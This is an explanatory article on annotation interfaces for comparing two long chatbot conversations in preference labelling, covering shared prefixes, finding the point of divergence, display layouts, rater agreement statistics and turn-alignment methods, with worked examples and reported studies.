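# Annotation interfaces that direct raters to the diverging turns of two compared conversations

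## The task of comparing two long conversations

A preference label records which of two texts a person judged better. Companies that build chat assistants collect many of these labels to train their models toward qualities such as helpfulness or tact, for which nobody has a formula. Raters, the people who supply the labels, sometimes compare two short answers and sometimes two whole conversations. Conversations can run to dozens of messages, and the two being compared often begin with identical messages. An interface can spare the rater some reading by pointing to where the conversations diverge. Whether this makes the labels better or worse depends on how much the rater needs the other messages to judge the conversations.

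### From a choice to a reward

Developers ask raters for choices because judging is easier than writing. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on the subject, Lambert illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, and a reader who could not write a good one can still say which is better.

A reward model turns such choices into numbers. It is a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and puts out a single score, r. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 in which the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

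P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

When two texts have equal scores, the reward model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. With a gap of one point, it predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring text about 73% of the time, and with a gap of two points, about 88%. Each time a rater picks text A over text B, training raises A's score relative to B's. With enough labels, the reward model can score replies that no rater has seen, so developers use it in place of the raters. The chat model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

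Labeling mistakes also end up in a reward model's score. Lambert lists the rating interface, along with tone, length and the rater's culture, among the influences that a reward model combines into that single score. Researchers have paid little attention to the interface. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) reviewed two of the best-known early RLHF projects and found hardly any discussion of why the rating screens looked as they did.

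### One running chat, or two finished conversations

One of those projects came from the AI company Anthropic, and later writers on rating interfaces still reproduce its screen as the standard example. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) hired crowdworkers, who do paid piecework online, to chat with a model about anything they liked. After each message, the worker sees two candidate replies and picks the more helpful and honest one on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with no midpoint. The chosen reply joins the conversation, the other disappears, and the worker writes the next message. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons.

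Workers rated their preferences on an eight-point scale, but Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference and treated the rest as wins of equal weight when training the reward model. Their first round of collection produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from a variant in which workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

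A rater on this screen has no history to catch up on. The worker wrote half of the conversation and read the other half as it arrived, so the earlier messages cost nothing extra at the moment of choice. The price is that nobody finds out where the rejected reply would have led. (The per-turn method in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) has the same structure, with a different model behind each reply.)

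The alternative is to let both conversations finish and then ask raters about them. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, put two finished conversations side by side, coloured the two speakers under comparison, greyed out their partners, and asked a two-choice question, such as which speaker the rater would prefer to talk to for a long conversation. They objected that single-turn comparison cannot catch a model that keeps repeating itself. This objection applies most strongly to the tests common at the time, in which researchers attached a model's reply to a history written by two humans. Anthropic's screen shows the assistant's earlier replies above the choice, so a worker can notice repetition but cannot judge a fault that would only have appeared two or three messages later.

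Raters have to read much more on the side-by-side screen. The PersonaChat conversations that Li and colleagues used were six to eight turns long by design, but recent material is longer. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) had six software engineers and researchers compare pairs of customer-service conversations between an AI agent and a simulated customer. The median conversation had 18 messages in the airline tasks and 48 in the telecom tasks. The instructions suggested about a minute per pair, which leaves well under a second per message for two telecom conversations of median length. The interface kept the company's policy, the agent's list of tools and the results of its searches closed until a rater clicked on them, so raters could presumably leave some of those messages shut. Even so, they could not have read everything else in a minute, and each rater had to decide alone what to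 skip.

Some projects have raters judge both individual rounds and whole dialogues. For *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text with other media, raters scored and compared the individual rounds of two dialogues before ranking the complete dialogues.

Skipping is risky because the comparison has several steps that all depend on reading. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps for two long answers to one query. The rater has to read the conversation so far and both answers in full, find the passages that correspond, form a preference about each difference, and then make one overall choice. Readers make mistakes at each step. They may read carelessly, forget what the first text contained, or fail to compare every point in one text with its counterpart in the other. Comparing two conversations is harder still, because an answer in the sixth message of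 one may come in the tenth message of the other.

### The parts of a dialogue pair

In an invented example, a tenant asks an assistant for help fitting out a small study and mentions that the landlord does not allow drilling. The assistant asks how big the room is, and the tenant replies that it is two metres by three and has to hold about two hundred books. The assistant proposes a desk under the window and the books along the long wall, and the tenant asks which shelves to buy. The assistant answers this question twice, which produces two conversations with the same opening turns. In conversation A, it recommends two freestanding bookcases in a couple of plain sentences. In conversation B, it recommends a rail system that screws to the wall, and lists the parts and the right bracket spacing. In both conversations, the tenant then asks about the price, and the assistant gives an estimate.

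A **turn** is one message by the user or the assistant, so each of these conversations has eight turns. A and B form a **dialogue pair**, which is two conversations shown to a rater, who says which is better. The **shared prefix** is the opening turns that are identical in both, here the first five. The **point of divergence** is the first turn that differs, here the sixth, where the assistant recommends shelves. The **tail** of a conversation is everything from the point of divergence onward, so each tail here has three turns. If both conversations had stopped at the sixth turn, they would have been a **final-turn pair**, because they would have differed only in the last assistant message.

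Pairs collected with Anthropic's screen differ only in the final turn, as do pairs in any dataset collected the same way. In the agent conversations of Chang and colleagues, the two conversations in a pair start from the same task and simulated customer but run separately from the beginning, so they may share no opening turns. Directing raters to the point of divergence helps most with pairs between these extremes, which share a long opening and then differ for several turns.

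### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers judge label quality by agreement and accuracy, which are easy to confuse. Agreement is how often raters give the same label to the same item. Accuracy is how often labels match a reference answer set independently of the raters being tested.

Raw agreement on preference tasks is modest. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's own researchers and the crowdworkers chose the same reply only about 63% of the time. In an earlier project on summaries, Gooding and colleagues report, pairs of raters agreed on 72% of comparisons. Two people who tossed coins would agree on about 50%, so these percentages look better than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

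κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected if each rater chose left or right at random, at their own overall rates. Suppose two raters agree on 78 of 100 pairs and each chooses the left-hand conversation half of the time. By chance, they would be expected to both choose left on 25 pairs and both choose right on another 25, so Pe is 0.50 and κ = (0.78 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.56. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

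The same 78% agreement gives a lower kappa when both raters favour the same side. If both chose left on 80 of the 100 pairs, chance agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa would fall to 0.31. Such side preferences are one reason to randomise which conversation appears on which side, as Chang and colleagues did. Their raters agreed on 67.6% of pairs on average, with a mean kappa of 0.35. The two raters who agreed most reached 81.3% and a kappa of 0.63, while the two who agreed least reached 56.0% and 0.12, only slightly better than chance.

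Measuring accuracy requires reference labels, and each way of getting them has a weakness. Researchers usually label a small set carefully and treat those labels as "golden". Bai and colleagues could not easily do this for open-ended conversations, because the topics varied and the models kept changing. Chang and colleagues instead secretly instructed the agent to behave better in one conversation of each pair, and used that conversation as the correct choice. This label matched the majority choice of three raters on 73% of 150 pairs, and on 85% of the pairs that remained after two language models had vetoed doubtful ones. When the label and the majority disagree, either may be wrong, since an agent does not always follow its instructions. Shi and colleagues treated the choices in Anthropic's published data as correct, so any errors Anthropic's crowdworkers made affect their accuracy figures.

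When two raters choose between two options, exactly one is right if they disagree, and both are right or both are wrong if they agree. Two raters who agree on 78 of 100 pairs therefore have an average accuracy between 11%, if every shared answer is wrong, and 89%, if every shared answer is right. If they erred independently and equally often, 78% agreement would mean an accuracy of about 87% each, but raters who look at the same screen tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for instance, often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

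Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. When Bai and colleagues had workers review one another's conversations, people who wrote about difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because the choice between two replies was harder. Li and colleagues, who chose their survey questions for high agreement, warned that high agreement does not guarantee that raters understood a question as its author intended.

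### Less reading, less context

Interface designers can choose from several aids. The most drastic is to remove the shared prefix and show only the tails. A screen can also keep all the text and mark the differences by matching passages across the two conversations and colouring or linking them. It can flag a turn, meaning that a rule, a model or a person has marked the turn as deserving attention. Or it can fold the earlier turns behind a button or replace them with a summary.

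All of these except marking can take text out of the rater's sight, and marking can still draw the eye away from unmarked text. The study-room pair fills a side-by-side screen with sixteen messages. Printing the shared prefix once cuts that to eleven and loses nothing, while hiding the prefix leaves six but also hides the ban on drilling, which is in the first turn. Raters who see only the tails will probably prefer B for its parts list and bracket spacing, and so they will agree on the wrong answer. A pair is context-dependent if its correct label can't be known from the tails alone, and raters who see only the tails of this pair can't tell that it is one.

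Whether hiding the shared prefix improves accuracy overall depends on how common context-dependent pairs are. As an invented example, if hiding it raised accuracy by 5 percentage points on ordinary pairs, because raters read the tails with more care, and lowered it by 40 points on context-dependent ones, overall accuracy would rise only if fewer than about one pair in nine were context-dependent. Measured figures are scarce. Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of hiding the shared prefix on pairs of long conversations, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as comparing summaries or single long answers.

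## Showing only the turns where two conversations differ

An annotation interface can hide the opening that two conversations share only if they have one and software can find where it ends. Long identical openings rarely arise by chance, so someone usually has to create them by forking a conversation. Where and how they fork it determines how much text a rater could skip.

### How conversations come to share an opening

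The simplest fork is two replies to one history, as on Anthropic's screen, and that history can be long. *AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025), a project on automated judges, took its test material from three public datasets and kept only pairs in which the user had written at least four messages. That left 19,885 pairs, which differ only in the final turn. Even the shortest pairs share seven turns before the two replies.

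The two conversations can also fork earlier and continue separately for several messages. A language model can play the user in each branch, so no person has to take part. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made pairs this way to train reward models. They observed that the common preference datasets hold mostly single-turn pairs (two answers to one question) and pairs that differ only in the final turn. Both kinds are practical to collect, but they give a reward model little evidence about faults that build up over a conversation. Skywork, the dataset they started from, has about 73,000 usable pairs and the same composition.

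Their Algorithm 1 produces pairs that differ over several rounds, a round being one user message and the reply to it:

1. Take an existing conversation, pick one of its rounds at random, and keep everything up to the end of that round. This seed becomes the shared prefix.
2. Make two copies of the seed, one for the conversation that will count as better ("chosen") and one for the conversation that will count as worse ("rejected").
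3. In each copy separately, have a model write the next user message.
4. In the chosen copy, have a model answer that message. In the rejected copy, tell the model to invent a related but different request and to write a good answer to the invented one.
5. Add the user message and the reply to each copy, and throw the invented request away.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, for up to five rounds in the published version.

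Suppose the tenant from the study-room example asks, in the rejected copy, which shelves to buy. The model might replace this with a question about how to arrange books on shelves and answer it well. The finished conversation contains the tenant's original question and a fluent reply that doesn't answer it. The next simulated user message responds to that reply, so the conversation stays coherent while its quality drops in every round.

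A rater would find such a pair harder to read than a final-turn pair. The model writes the two user messages in step 3 independently, so the conversations normally diverge at a user turn. Neither question is a fault, and the rater has to judge each reply against its own question. The tails are also long. Each has ten turns after five simulated rounds, while the shared prefix has at most ten because the seeds come from conversations of at most five rounds.

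The algorithm produced 31,000 of these pairs, and the way each pair was built determines its label, so no human rated them. To test the result, Li, Zhang and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of several candidate replies in each of three rounds, then had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judge which finished conversation was better. Gemini more often preferred the conversations steered by the reward model trained on the new pairs. Gemini had also written both sides of those training conversations, so this preference may partly reflect its own tendencies. RewardBench, a standard test of mostly single-turn pairs with fixed answers, avoids that problem, and accuracy on it rose from 85.7% to 87.2%.

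Forking can also happen in every round, which produces a tree. To build the conversations in *InterMT*, the team had models propose ten follow-up questions in each round and kept one to three, then sampled at least ten answers to each question and kept two to four. With one question and two answers per round, five rounds would give 32 complete conversations. Each would share only the opening question with 16 of the others, and everything except the last answer with one. Teams that pair conversations from a tree can therefore choose the length of the shared prefix.

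### Finding the point of divergence

Software finds the shared prefix by normalising both conversations, comparing them turn by turn from the start, and stopping at the first mismatch. Normalising removes differences that no reader would notice, such as a space at the end of a line. Two turns match if they have the same speaker and the same normalised text.

The comparison must not resume after the first mismatch, because later turns with the same wording can mean different things. In the study-room pair, the tenant could ask "what would that cost?" in both conversations, but "that" would refer to bookcases in A and to a rail system in B.

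Hugging Face's TRL, a library for training models, includes a ready-made version of this procedure. According to the *TRL documentation*, some preference datasets store the conversation history inside both texts instead of in a separate field. For these, Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* include a function that finds the longest run of turns common to both conversations and returns it separately from what remains of each. In the worked example, both conversations open with a question about the colour of the sky. The function returns the question as the shared part and "It is blue" and "It is green" as the remainders.

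A rating screen needs the same three pieces. Some datasets store each conversation as a single string instead of a list of turns, and the longest common opening of two strings can end mid-sentence, here after "It is". The software then has to move the cut back to the start of that turn.

Cutting too early makes the rater read some identical messages twice, while cutting too late hides a real difference without the rater knowing. Turns that may or may not differ therefore belong in the tails.

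Extra spaces are harmless in ordinary prose, but indentation changes what a Python program does. When comparing turns, software can ignore extra spaces outside code and match whitespace exactly inside it. Raters should see the original text in either case.

System prompts are instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation begins. The two models being compared may have different system prompts, or the same one with a different date in it. If software counts the system prompt as the first turn, it will find a difference there even when the conversations themselves start identically. Comparing system prompts separately solves this, but a real difference between them still matters, since refusing a refund may be correct under one and wrong under the other. Raters cannot always be shown the system prompts, because a prompt can reveal which side is supposed to win, as the secret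 instructions that Chang and colleagues gave their agent would have done.

Tool outputs are the results a model gets back from a search or a database. Two runs of the same lookup often return different timestamps or request numbers, which software can mask before comparing the outputs. But a changed price or a sold-out flight must still count as a difference, because an agent that behaved differently may have been responding properly to different facts.

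Users also create branches by editing their messages, for example by correcting a typo in the third turn and resending it. An exact comparison correctly marks the third turn as the point of divergence, since the later replies respond to different text, but the rater may waste time looking for significance in the typo.

Exact matching works worst when two conversations differ slightly early on. If one assistant opens with "Sure, happy to help" and the other with "Happy to help", the match ends at the second turn, even if the next eight turns are nearly the same. A looser rule could treat two turns as identical when 95% of their words agree. But adding "not" to a forty-word message leaves more than 95% of the words unchanged, so this rule could treat a landlord's message that allows drilling as identical to one that doesn't. An interface can avoid this mistake by using exact matching to decide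 where the conversations split, then marking the differences between similar turns after that point.

Faulty records also cause mismatches: for example, an extra empty message in one conversation moves every later turn down by one place, so none of them match. Ramnath and colleagues removed conversations with a broken order, such as two user turns in a row, and pairs whose two replies were identical and so had no point of divergence.

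### Three ways to lay out the pair

Once software has found the cut, a designer can print both conversations in full, in two columns. The designer can also print the shared prefix once and put the two tails side by side beneath it, or show the tails and nothing else. Take a pair with 12 shared turns and 4 diverging turns on each side, at 150 words a turn, and a rater who reads 240 words a minute:

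| Display | Turns on screen | Words | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full columns | 32 | 4,800 | 20 |
| Prefix once, two tails | 20 | 3,000 | 12.5 |
| Tails only | 8 | 1,200 | 5 |

Each step down the table saves seven and a half minutes, but only hiding the prefix costs the rater any evidence. (A folded prefix, which the rater can open with a click, falls between printing the prefix once and hiding it.)

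Twenty minutes is probably an overestimate for the two columns, because most raters will notice that the openings look alike and start to skim. But skimming is risky, because raters don't know where the texts stop being identical and have to check for that as they read. Printing the shared prefix once removes the need for this check.

Even the five minutes for the tails alone are several times the minute or so per pair that Chang and colleagues suggested.

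If two conversations share s turns and then have d diverging turns each, showing both in full takes 2(s + d) turns, showing the shared turns once takes s + 2d, and showing only the diverging turns takes 2d. Hiding the shared turns when they already appear only once therefore removes s/(s + 2d) of the remaining turns. This is 60% in the example and 78% for the shortest pairs of Ramnath and colleagues, which have seven shared turns and one diverging turn on each side. For a pair made by Algorithm 1 with the full five simulated rounds, it is at most a third, because so many turns diverge.

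Hiding the prefix saves the largest share of reading on final-turn pairs, but a strict tails-only display makes the least sense for those pairs. The last user message is part of the shared prefix, so the rater would see two answers and no question. The study-room pair has the same problem, since the tenant asks in the fifth turn which shelves to buy and the tails begin with the sixth. A usable version has to keep at least the last shared user message, which adds 150 words to the rater's reading.

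### What labelling tools offer

Most tools that companies use to collect preference labels show the conversation history once, because they are designed for pairs that differ only in the final turn. Labelbox's *LLM human preference* editor takes a file with one list of messages and a separate list of model outputs. In the sample file, a customer and a shopping assistant exchange four messages about vacuum cleaners, followed by two candidate replies. The rater compares the replies side by side and classifies them with buttons, a checklist or free text. Each output has room for a title, one block of content and the name of the model configuration. The format has no separate place for a second user message, so a pair from Algorithm 1 would fit only if someone pasted ten messages into a single reply.

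The template in Label Studio's *Side-by-Side LLM Output Comparison* is simpler still. It puts one prompt in a box at the top and two answers below it, and the rater clicks the better answer. A team could paste a whole conversation history into the prompt box, but the template would treat it as one piece of text, not a list of turns.

Other tools show two complete items side by side. Potato's *Pairwise Comparison Annotation* shows two tiles and lets the rater click one or move a slider to show how strong the preference is. LangSmith, LangChain's review tool, has a queue that shows two runs side by side, where a run is one recorded execution of an application. Whole conversations, which LangSmith calls threads, go into a different queue that shows one item at a time, although LangChain says that reviewing an entire thread captures quality signals that a single run cannot.

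None of these layouts shows two long continuations below a single shared history. A team comparing such pairs would probably have to adapt a template or build its own screen.

### What a label records under each display

Let z stand for the shared prefix and a and b for the two tails. A rater who reads everything is comparing z followed by a with z followed by b. The gap in scores that the Bradley–Terry model fits to this choice is:

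r(z, a) − r(z, b)

Anything good or bad in the shared prefix counts equally for both conversations and cancels out. In principle, then, a rater who sees both conversations in full and is asked which is better should choose the same side as a rater who sees the prefix once and is asked which continuation is better given that history. Real raters might choose differently, because someone judging whole conversations may feel that two texts with 12 of 16 turns in common are about equally good, and then choose carelessly.

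Raters need to see the shared prefix because it affects the quality of the tails, even though its own quality cancels in the comparison. The ban on drilling adds nothing to the score of either study-room conversation, but it determines which advice about shelves is right. A rater who sees only the tails has to compare a with b under an imagined history.

Reward-model training doesn't account for whether raters read the prefix. The reward model that Li, Zhang and colleagues trained takes the whole conversation as input either way. Suppose three in four raters prefer the screw-in rails when they see only the tails. Training on their labels would push the model to score the rails about 1.1 points above the bookcases, because a gap of that size corresponds to a 75% preference. If nine in ten raters who had read the ban would choose the bookcases, the bookcases should instead score about 2.2 points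 higher. The reward model would learn to give a higher score to the reply that ignores the ban, even though the ban is in its input.

Developers could avoid this mismatch between the labels and the input by training the reward model on the tails alone. But the model could then never mark down a reply for contradicting the prefix.

The later turns, after two conversations diverge, matter too. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed methods that train a model on preferences between two complete conversations with the same starting context. They argue that labels on single messages can be badly misleading, because the value of a message depends on what comes later. In their example, a chatbot that lacks the information to answer a question well can either answer anyway or ask the user for details. A rater can hardly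 tell which is better without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does with the response. Likewise, an opening price in a negotiation that looks too high may turn out to be part of a good strategy.

By this argument, a screen that directs raters to the point of divergence should show everything from there to the end, not just the first message that differs. The argument rests on reasoning and training experiments. Shani and colleagues trained simulated teachers to hold lessons with simulated students, and their whole-conversation methods did better than methods that treat each message separately. They did not compare human raters' labels in the two settings.

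### Separate labels for rounds and for conversations

A label on a whole tail gives the reward model no information about which message led to the preference. Some tools let teams collect labels at more than one level. Kili Technology distinguishes a single reply, a round and a whole conversation, and HumanSignal, which sells Label Studio's enterprise version, has a template with four criteria for each turn and four for the conversation.

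In *InterMT*, the clearest example of this, raters scored every round from 0 to 3 on four dimensions: whether the text and image matched, how good the image looked, whether the reply fitted the earlier conversation, and how good the writing was. For complete conversations they used five more, including awareness of context, completeness, and whether the assistant carried out the crucial steps in a sensible order.

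Raters agreed on 83% to 86% of judgments about rounds and 81% to 84% of those about conversations. These percentages include agreement by chance. The difference between rounds and conversations is small compared with the margins of error of two to three and a half points. On three dimensions, the team also measured agreement when raters wrote down their reasons and criticisms, and it was 1.7 to 4.6 points higher.

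Raters who label individual rounds still need to read the history, because one of the four dimensions they score for each round is whether the reply is consistent with the earlier conversation.

*InterMT* trained reward models on both kinds of label, using the formula above but splitting the conversation in different places. In "prefix preference", z is the whole history up to the current user message, and a and b are two candidate replies to that message, so the two conversations in every training pair differ only in the final turn. In "chain-based preference", z is only the opening question, and a and b are everything that follows. The conversations in these pairs differ from the first answer onward, so hiding the opening question they share would save raters almost no reading.

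The models trained on rounds predicted human choices better than the models trained on whole conversations. This seems to contradict Shani and colleagues, who expected labels on single messages to mislead. Part of the explanation may be timing. The *InterMT* dialogues were complete before anyone rated them, so raters could presumably see how a reply worked out before scoring it, whereas a worker on Anthropic's screen chooses before the conversation continues. The number of labels may also contribute, since a five-round conversation yields five judgments of rounds but only one of the whole conversation.

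## Matching and marking the differences between two conversations

After the shared prefix, the rater still has two tails to compare, and people do not always spot where a conversation changes course. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DialFork*, simulated service conversations, then replayed each one from the same random seed and gave the agent a faulty instruction partway through, such as to skip steps or pursue a different goal. Thirty volunteers judged 428 of the conversations. They placed the start of the faulty behaviour exactly at the switch in 67% of cases and within one assistant turn of it in 77%. Some of the misses are understandable, because a faulty instruction need not affect the next reply, and the volunteers did not have the faultless version to compare. Software that has both versions can identify the first difference exactly. After that turn, it has to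 work out which parts of the two tails correspond before it can mark how they differ.

### Marking words

A word-level comparison finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order and marks the rest. It works well on near-copies. If the assistant words a price estimate identically in both conversations but gives €180 in one and €240 in the other, the comparison marks only those two figures, and the rater sees the difference at a glance. Replayed conversations contain such near-copies. When Burdisso and colleagues reproduced openings with the same seed, the openings sometimes came back with small rewordings. Marking the changed words lets a rater quickly see that such a change is trivial.

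Word-by-word comparison works poorly on two answers written separately, because they share too few words. Suppose that in the study-room example, conversation A contains the sentence "Two freestanding bookcases would fit along the long wall" and conversation B contains "A rail system screwed to the long wall would hold two hundred books". The longest shared sequence is "the long wall", so the comparison marks 16 of the 22 words. The landlord does not allow drilling, so "screwed" is the deciding word, but it gets the same colour as "system" and "hundred".

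Marking the words that differ becomes useless when the user's messages differ too, as in the pairs that Li, Zhang and colleagues generated for training reward models. If one user message asks about brackets and the other about paint, the replies will differ in almost every noun, even if both are good answers. The rater needs to see each reply next to its own question, and next to the turn in the other conversation that serves the same purpose, if there is one.

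One remedy for the excess of colour is to mark what the texts share instead of what differs. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Tenney and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool that shows in green the words that appear in both answers. The tool is meant for developers who want to understand the verdicts of automatic judges, so it also counts phrases across hundreds of answers, for instance to show that one model writes "Here's an example" far more often than the other. A longer version of the paper reports a survey of 26 repeat users. Twenty-two were satisfied with how easily they could read individual responses, and 20 of the 24 who answered the question said that the tool helped them tell two models apart with confidence. People who disliked the tool had probably stopped using it before the survey, and nobody measured whether the green words led to more accurate judgments.

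### Pairing turns by position or by meaning

The simplest way to pair turns is by position, matching the first turn of one tail with the first turn of the other, and so on. This needs no language model, and a rater can always tell why two turns appear side by side. It fails once one conversation contains an extra exchange, because every later turn is then paired with the wrong one.

Suppose in conversation B, the tenant asks whether the rails come in white before asking about the price. Tail A still has three turns and tail B now has five. Pairing by position puts A's price question opposite B's question about colour, and A's price estimate opposite B's answer about colour.

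Pairing by meaning avoids this. An embedding model converts each turn into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, with 1 for the closest match and values near 0 for unrelated texts. The similarities for the two tails might look like this, with a dash where the speakers differ:

| | b1: suggests rails | b2: asks about white | b3: says yes, white | b4: asks price | b5: gives price |
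|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1: suggests bookcases | 0.6 | – | 0.3 | – | 0.2 |
| a2: asks price | – | 0.3 | – | 1.0 | – |
| a3: gives price | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | – | 0.8 |

The software now looks for the set of pairs with the highest total similarity, under two conditions: the pairs must keep the order of both conversations, and each unmatched turn costs a fixed penalty, g. Biologists use the same method, called Needleman–Wunsch alignment, to compare genetic sequences. It fills in a table in which S(i,j) is the best score for aligning the first i turns of A with the first j turns of B:

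S(i,j) = max{S(i−1,j−1) + sim(a_i,b_j), S(i−1,j) − g, S(i,j−1) − g}

The three options are to match a_i with b_j, to leave a_i unmatched, and to leave b_j unmatched. The table starts with S(0,0) = 0, and its first row and column fall by g at each step, because a turn that faces nothing is unmatched. With g = 0.2, the example gives:

| | start | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 | b5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
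| start | **0** | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| a1 | −0.2 | **0.6** | **0.4** | **0.2** | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| a2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | **1.2** | 1.0 |
| a3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | **2.0** |

In the cell for a2 and b4, matching the two price questions adds 1.0 to the 0.2 diagonally above and to the left, giving 1.2. Leaving a2 unmatched gives 0.0 − 0.2 = −0.2, and leaving b4 unmatched gives 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the software keeps 1.2. To recover the pairs, it starts at the bottom right and follows the choices that produced each score back along the bold cells. A diagonal step is a match and a sideways step is an unmatched turn. The result pairs a1 with b1, a2 with b4 and a3 with b5, and leaves b2 and b3 unmatched. It scores 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 2.0, while pairing by position scores 0.7.

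The price questions now share a row on screen, and the exchange about white rails sits opposite a blank space. That exchange is harmless, but an unmatched turn can be the most important difference between the two conversations, such as a warning that only one assistant gave, so an interface should show unmatched turns as clearly as matched ones.

Alignment is fast enough for an annotation interface. Its running time grows with the product of the two conversations' lengths, according to *Enhanced Playback of Automated Service Emulation Models Using Entropy Analysis* (2016). Aligning two telecom conversations of 48 messages each, the median length in Chang and colleagues' data, requires a table of about 2,300 cells. In *We've had this conversation before*, Lavi, Rabinovich and colleagues (2021) aligned customer-service conversations at IBM in 5 to 6 milliseconds per pair with precomputed embeddings,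 and in almost 200 milliseconds without them.

### Where alignment goes wrong

The penalty for unmatched turns is hard to set. Lavi and colleagues used the same recurrence but minimised a total penalty instead of maximising a score. An unmatched turn adds 1 to the total, and a matched pair adds the distance between the two turns multiplied by a factor α. If α is 1, even a pair of unrelated turns adds no more than one unmatched turn does. They show that, with this setting, the software pairs the turns of two ten-turn conversations about film tickets by position. One customer's "I'd love Captain Marvel" is matched with the other's request to look for different films.

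They therefore tried values of α from 1 to 5 and settled on 2.2 for one set of conversations and 2.7 for the other. With these values, two turns are better left unmatched when their cosine similarity is below about 0.09 in the first set and 0.26 in the second. Subtracting a fixed amount from every similarity in the recurrence above would have the same effect, since poor matches would then score below −2g. The best value differed between two sets of English service conversations, so a team would have to tune it on its own data.

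Lavi and colleagues also forbade matches between a customer's turn and an agent's, which is why the example has dashes. To test this rule, they correlated their distances, with and without it, with a second measure built from labels of what each message does, such as asking for a date. Without the rule, the correlation fell from 0.301 to 0.267 on real questions from a Microsoft support forum and hardly changed on scripted conversations, from 0.540 to 0.538.

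People's judgments of how similar two conversations are seem to match alignment better than averaged embeddings. Lavi and colleagues asked crowdworkers which of two conversations was more like a third, using only cases where the two methods gave opposite answers. At least four of five workers agreed in 229 of 500 cases, and their choice matched the alignment in 73% of those. In the other 271 cases, the workers had no clear agreement about which conversations were more alike.

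An alignment that keeps the order of both conversations can also miss matching topics. If the tenant asks about price and then delivery in A, and about delivery and then price in B, an ordered alignment can link only one of the two topics. Free matching instead pairs each turn with its closest counterpart anywhere in the other conversation. Burdisso and colleagues compared the two approaches on their forked dialogues. Each faultless dialogue had forks at four positions, and an earlier fork should lead to a more different dialogue, so a good distance measure should put the four in the right order. They scored the orderings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 on average for a random one. Free matching scored 0.81 to 0.85, depending on the embedding model, and ordered alignment scored 0.72 to 0.74.

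This test does not settle which method is better for a rating screen. Its ordered method could not leave any turn unmatched, so it had to pair an extra question with something. The test also measured distances between whole dialogues without checking whether individual turns were paired correctly. Free matching can link one turn to several others, which makes the lines on the screen cross. A sensible compromise would be to use ordered alignment for the layout and show links between distant turns only when the rater points at one of those turns.

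Neither approach can show whether two linked turns agree, because adding "not" to a sentence barely changes its embedding. A link should therefore mean only that the two turns are worth comparing. Aligning the tails also leaves out evidence from the shared prefix, such as the ban on drilling.

### Splitting answers into claims

The most thorough test of matching and marking in preference labelling comes from Shi and colleagues, who worked below the level of turns. Their interface, DxHF, processes two long answers to the same query in three stages:

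1. GPT-4o splits every sentence into claims, short statements with one piece of information each, keeping the original words as far as possible. A sentence about an actor who has written and directed two short films and is now developing a feature becomes four claims.
2. Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation. The screen prints less relevant claims in paler text.
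3. The software links claims with similar embeddings across the two answers and labels each link with a keyword.

The claims appear in two columns between the original answers, with the keywords in the middle. When a rater points at a claim, the screen highlights its links and the corresponding claims on the other side. Claims keep their original order unless the rater sorts them by relevance. A button hides everything except the two answers. Shi and colleagues also tried coloured backgrounds and direct lines between claims, but dropped both because they cluttered the screen.

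The first test of the idea used simulated raters and 50 pairs from Anthropic's published data. GPT-4o scored the helpfulness of a text from 0 to 1, and the simulated rater chose between the two answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, which multiplies the scores by a number β. When β is 0 the rater guesses, and when it is 10 the rater almost always picks the higher score. Some simulated raters scored each answer as a whole, and others scored it claim by claim. The claim-based raters used all the claims, only the relevant ones, or only the relevant ones with extra weight on linked claims. This third version was the most accurate at every value of β, and all three claim-based versions beat whole-answer scoring when β was below 2.

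Part of this advantage may come from adding up the claim scores, which the printed formula does even though the text describes an average. Suppose one answer deserves a score of 0.8 and the other 0.6. At β = 1, a rater who scores whole answers picks the better one 55% of the time. If each answer has ten claims with those same scores, the totals are 8 and 6, and the rater picks the better answer 88% of the time. Splitting the answers would then make a careless simulated rater more accurate without giving it any new information.

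Shi and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers online. Each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side screen in the same visual style, and the order of the screens varied between participants. People matched the reference choice in 66.3% of comparisons with DxHF and 61.6% with the ordinary screen (p = 0.03), but took 18 seconds longer per comparison on average with DxHF. That is about one more correct label in every 21 comparisons, for roughly six minutes of extra rating time.

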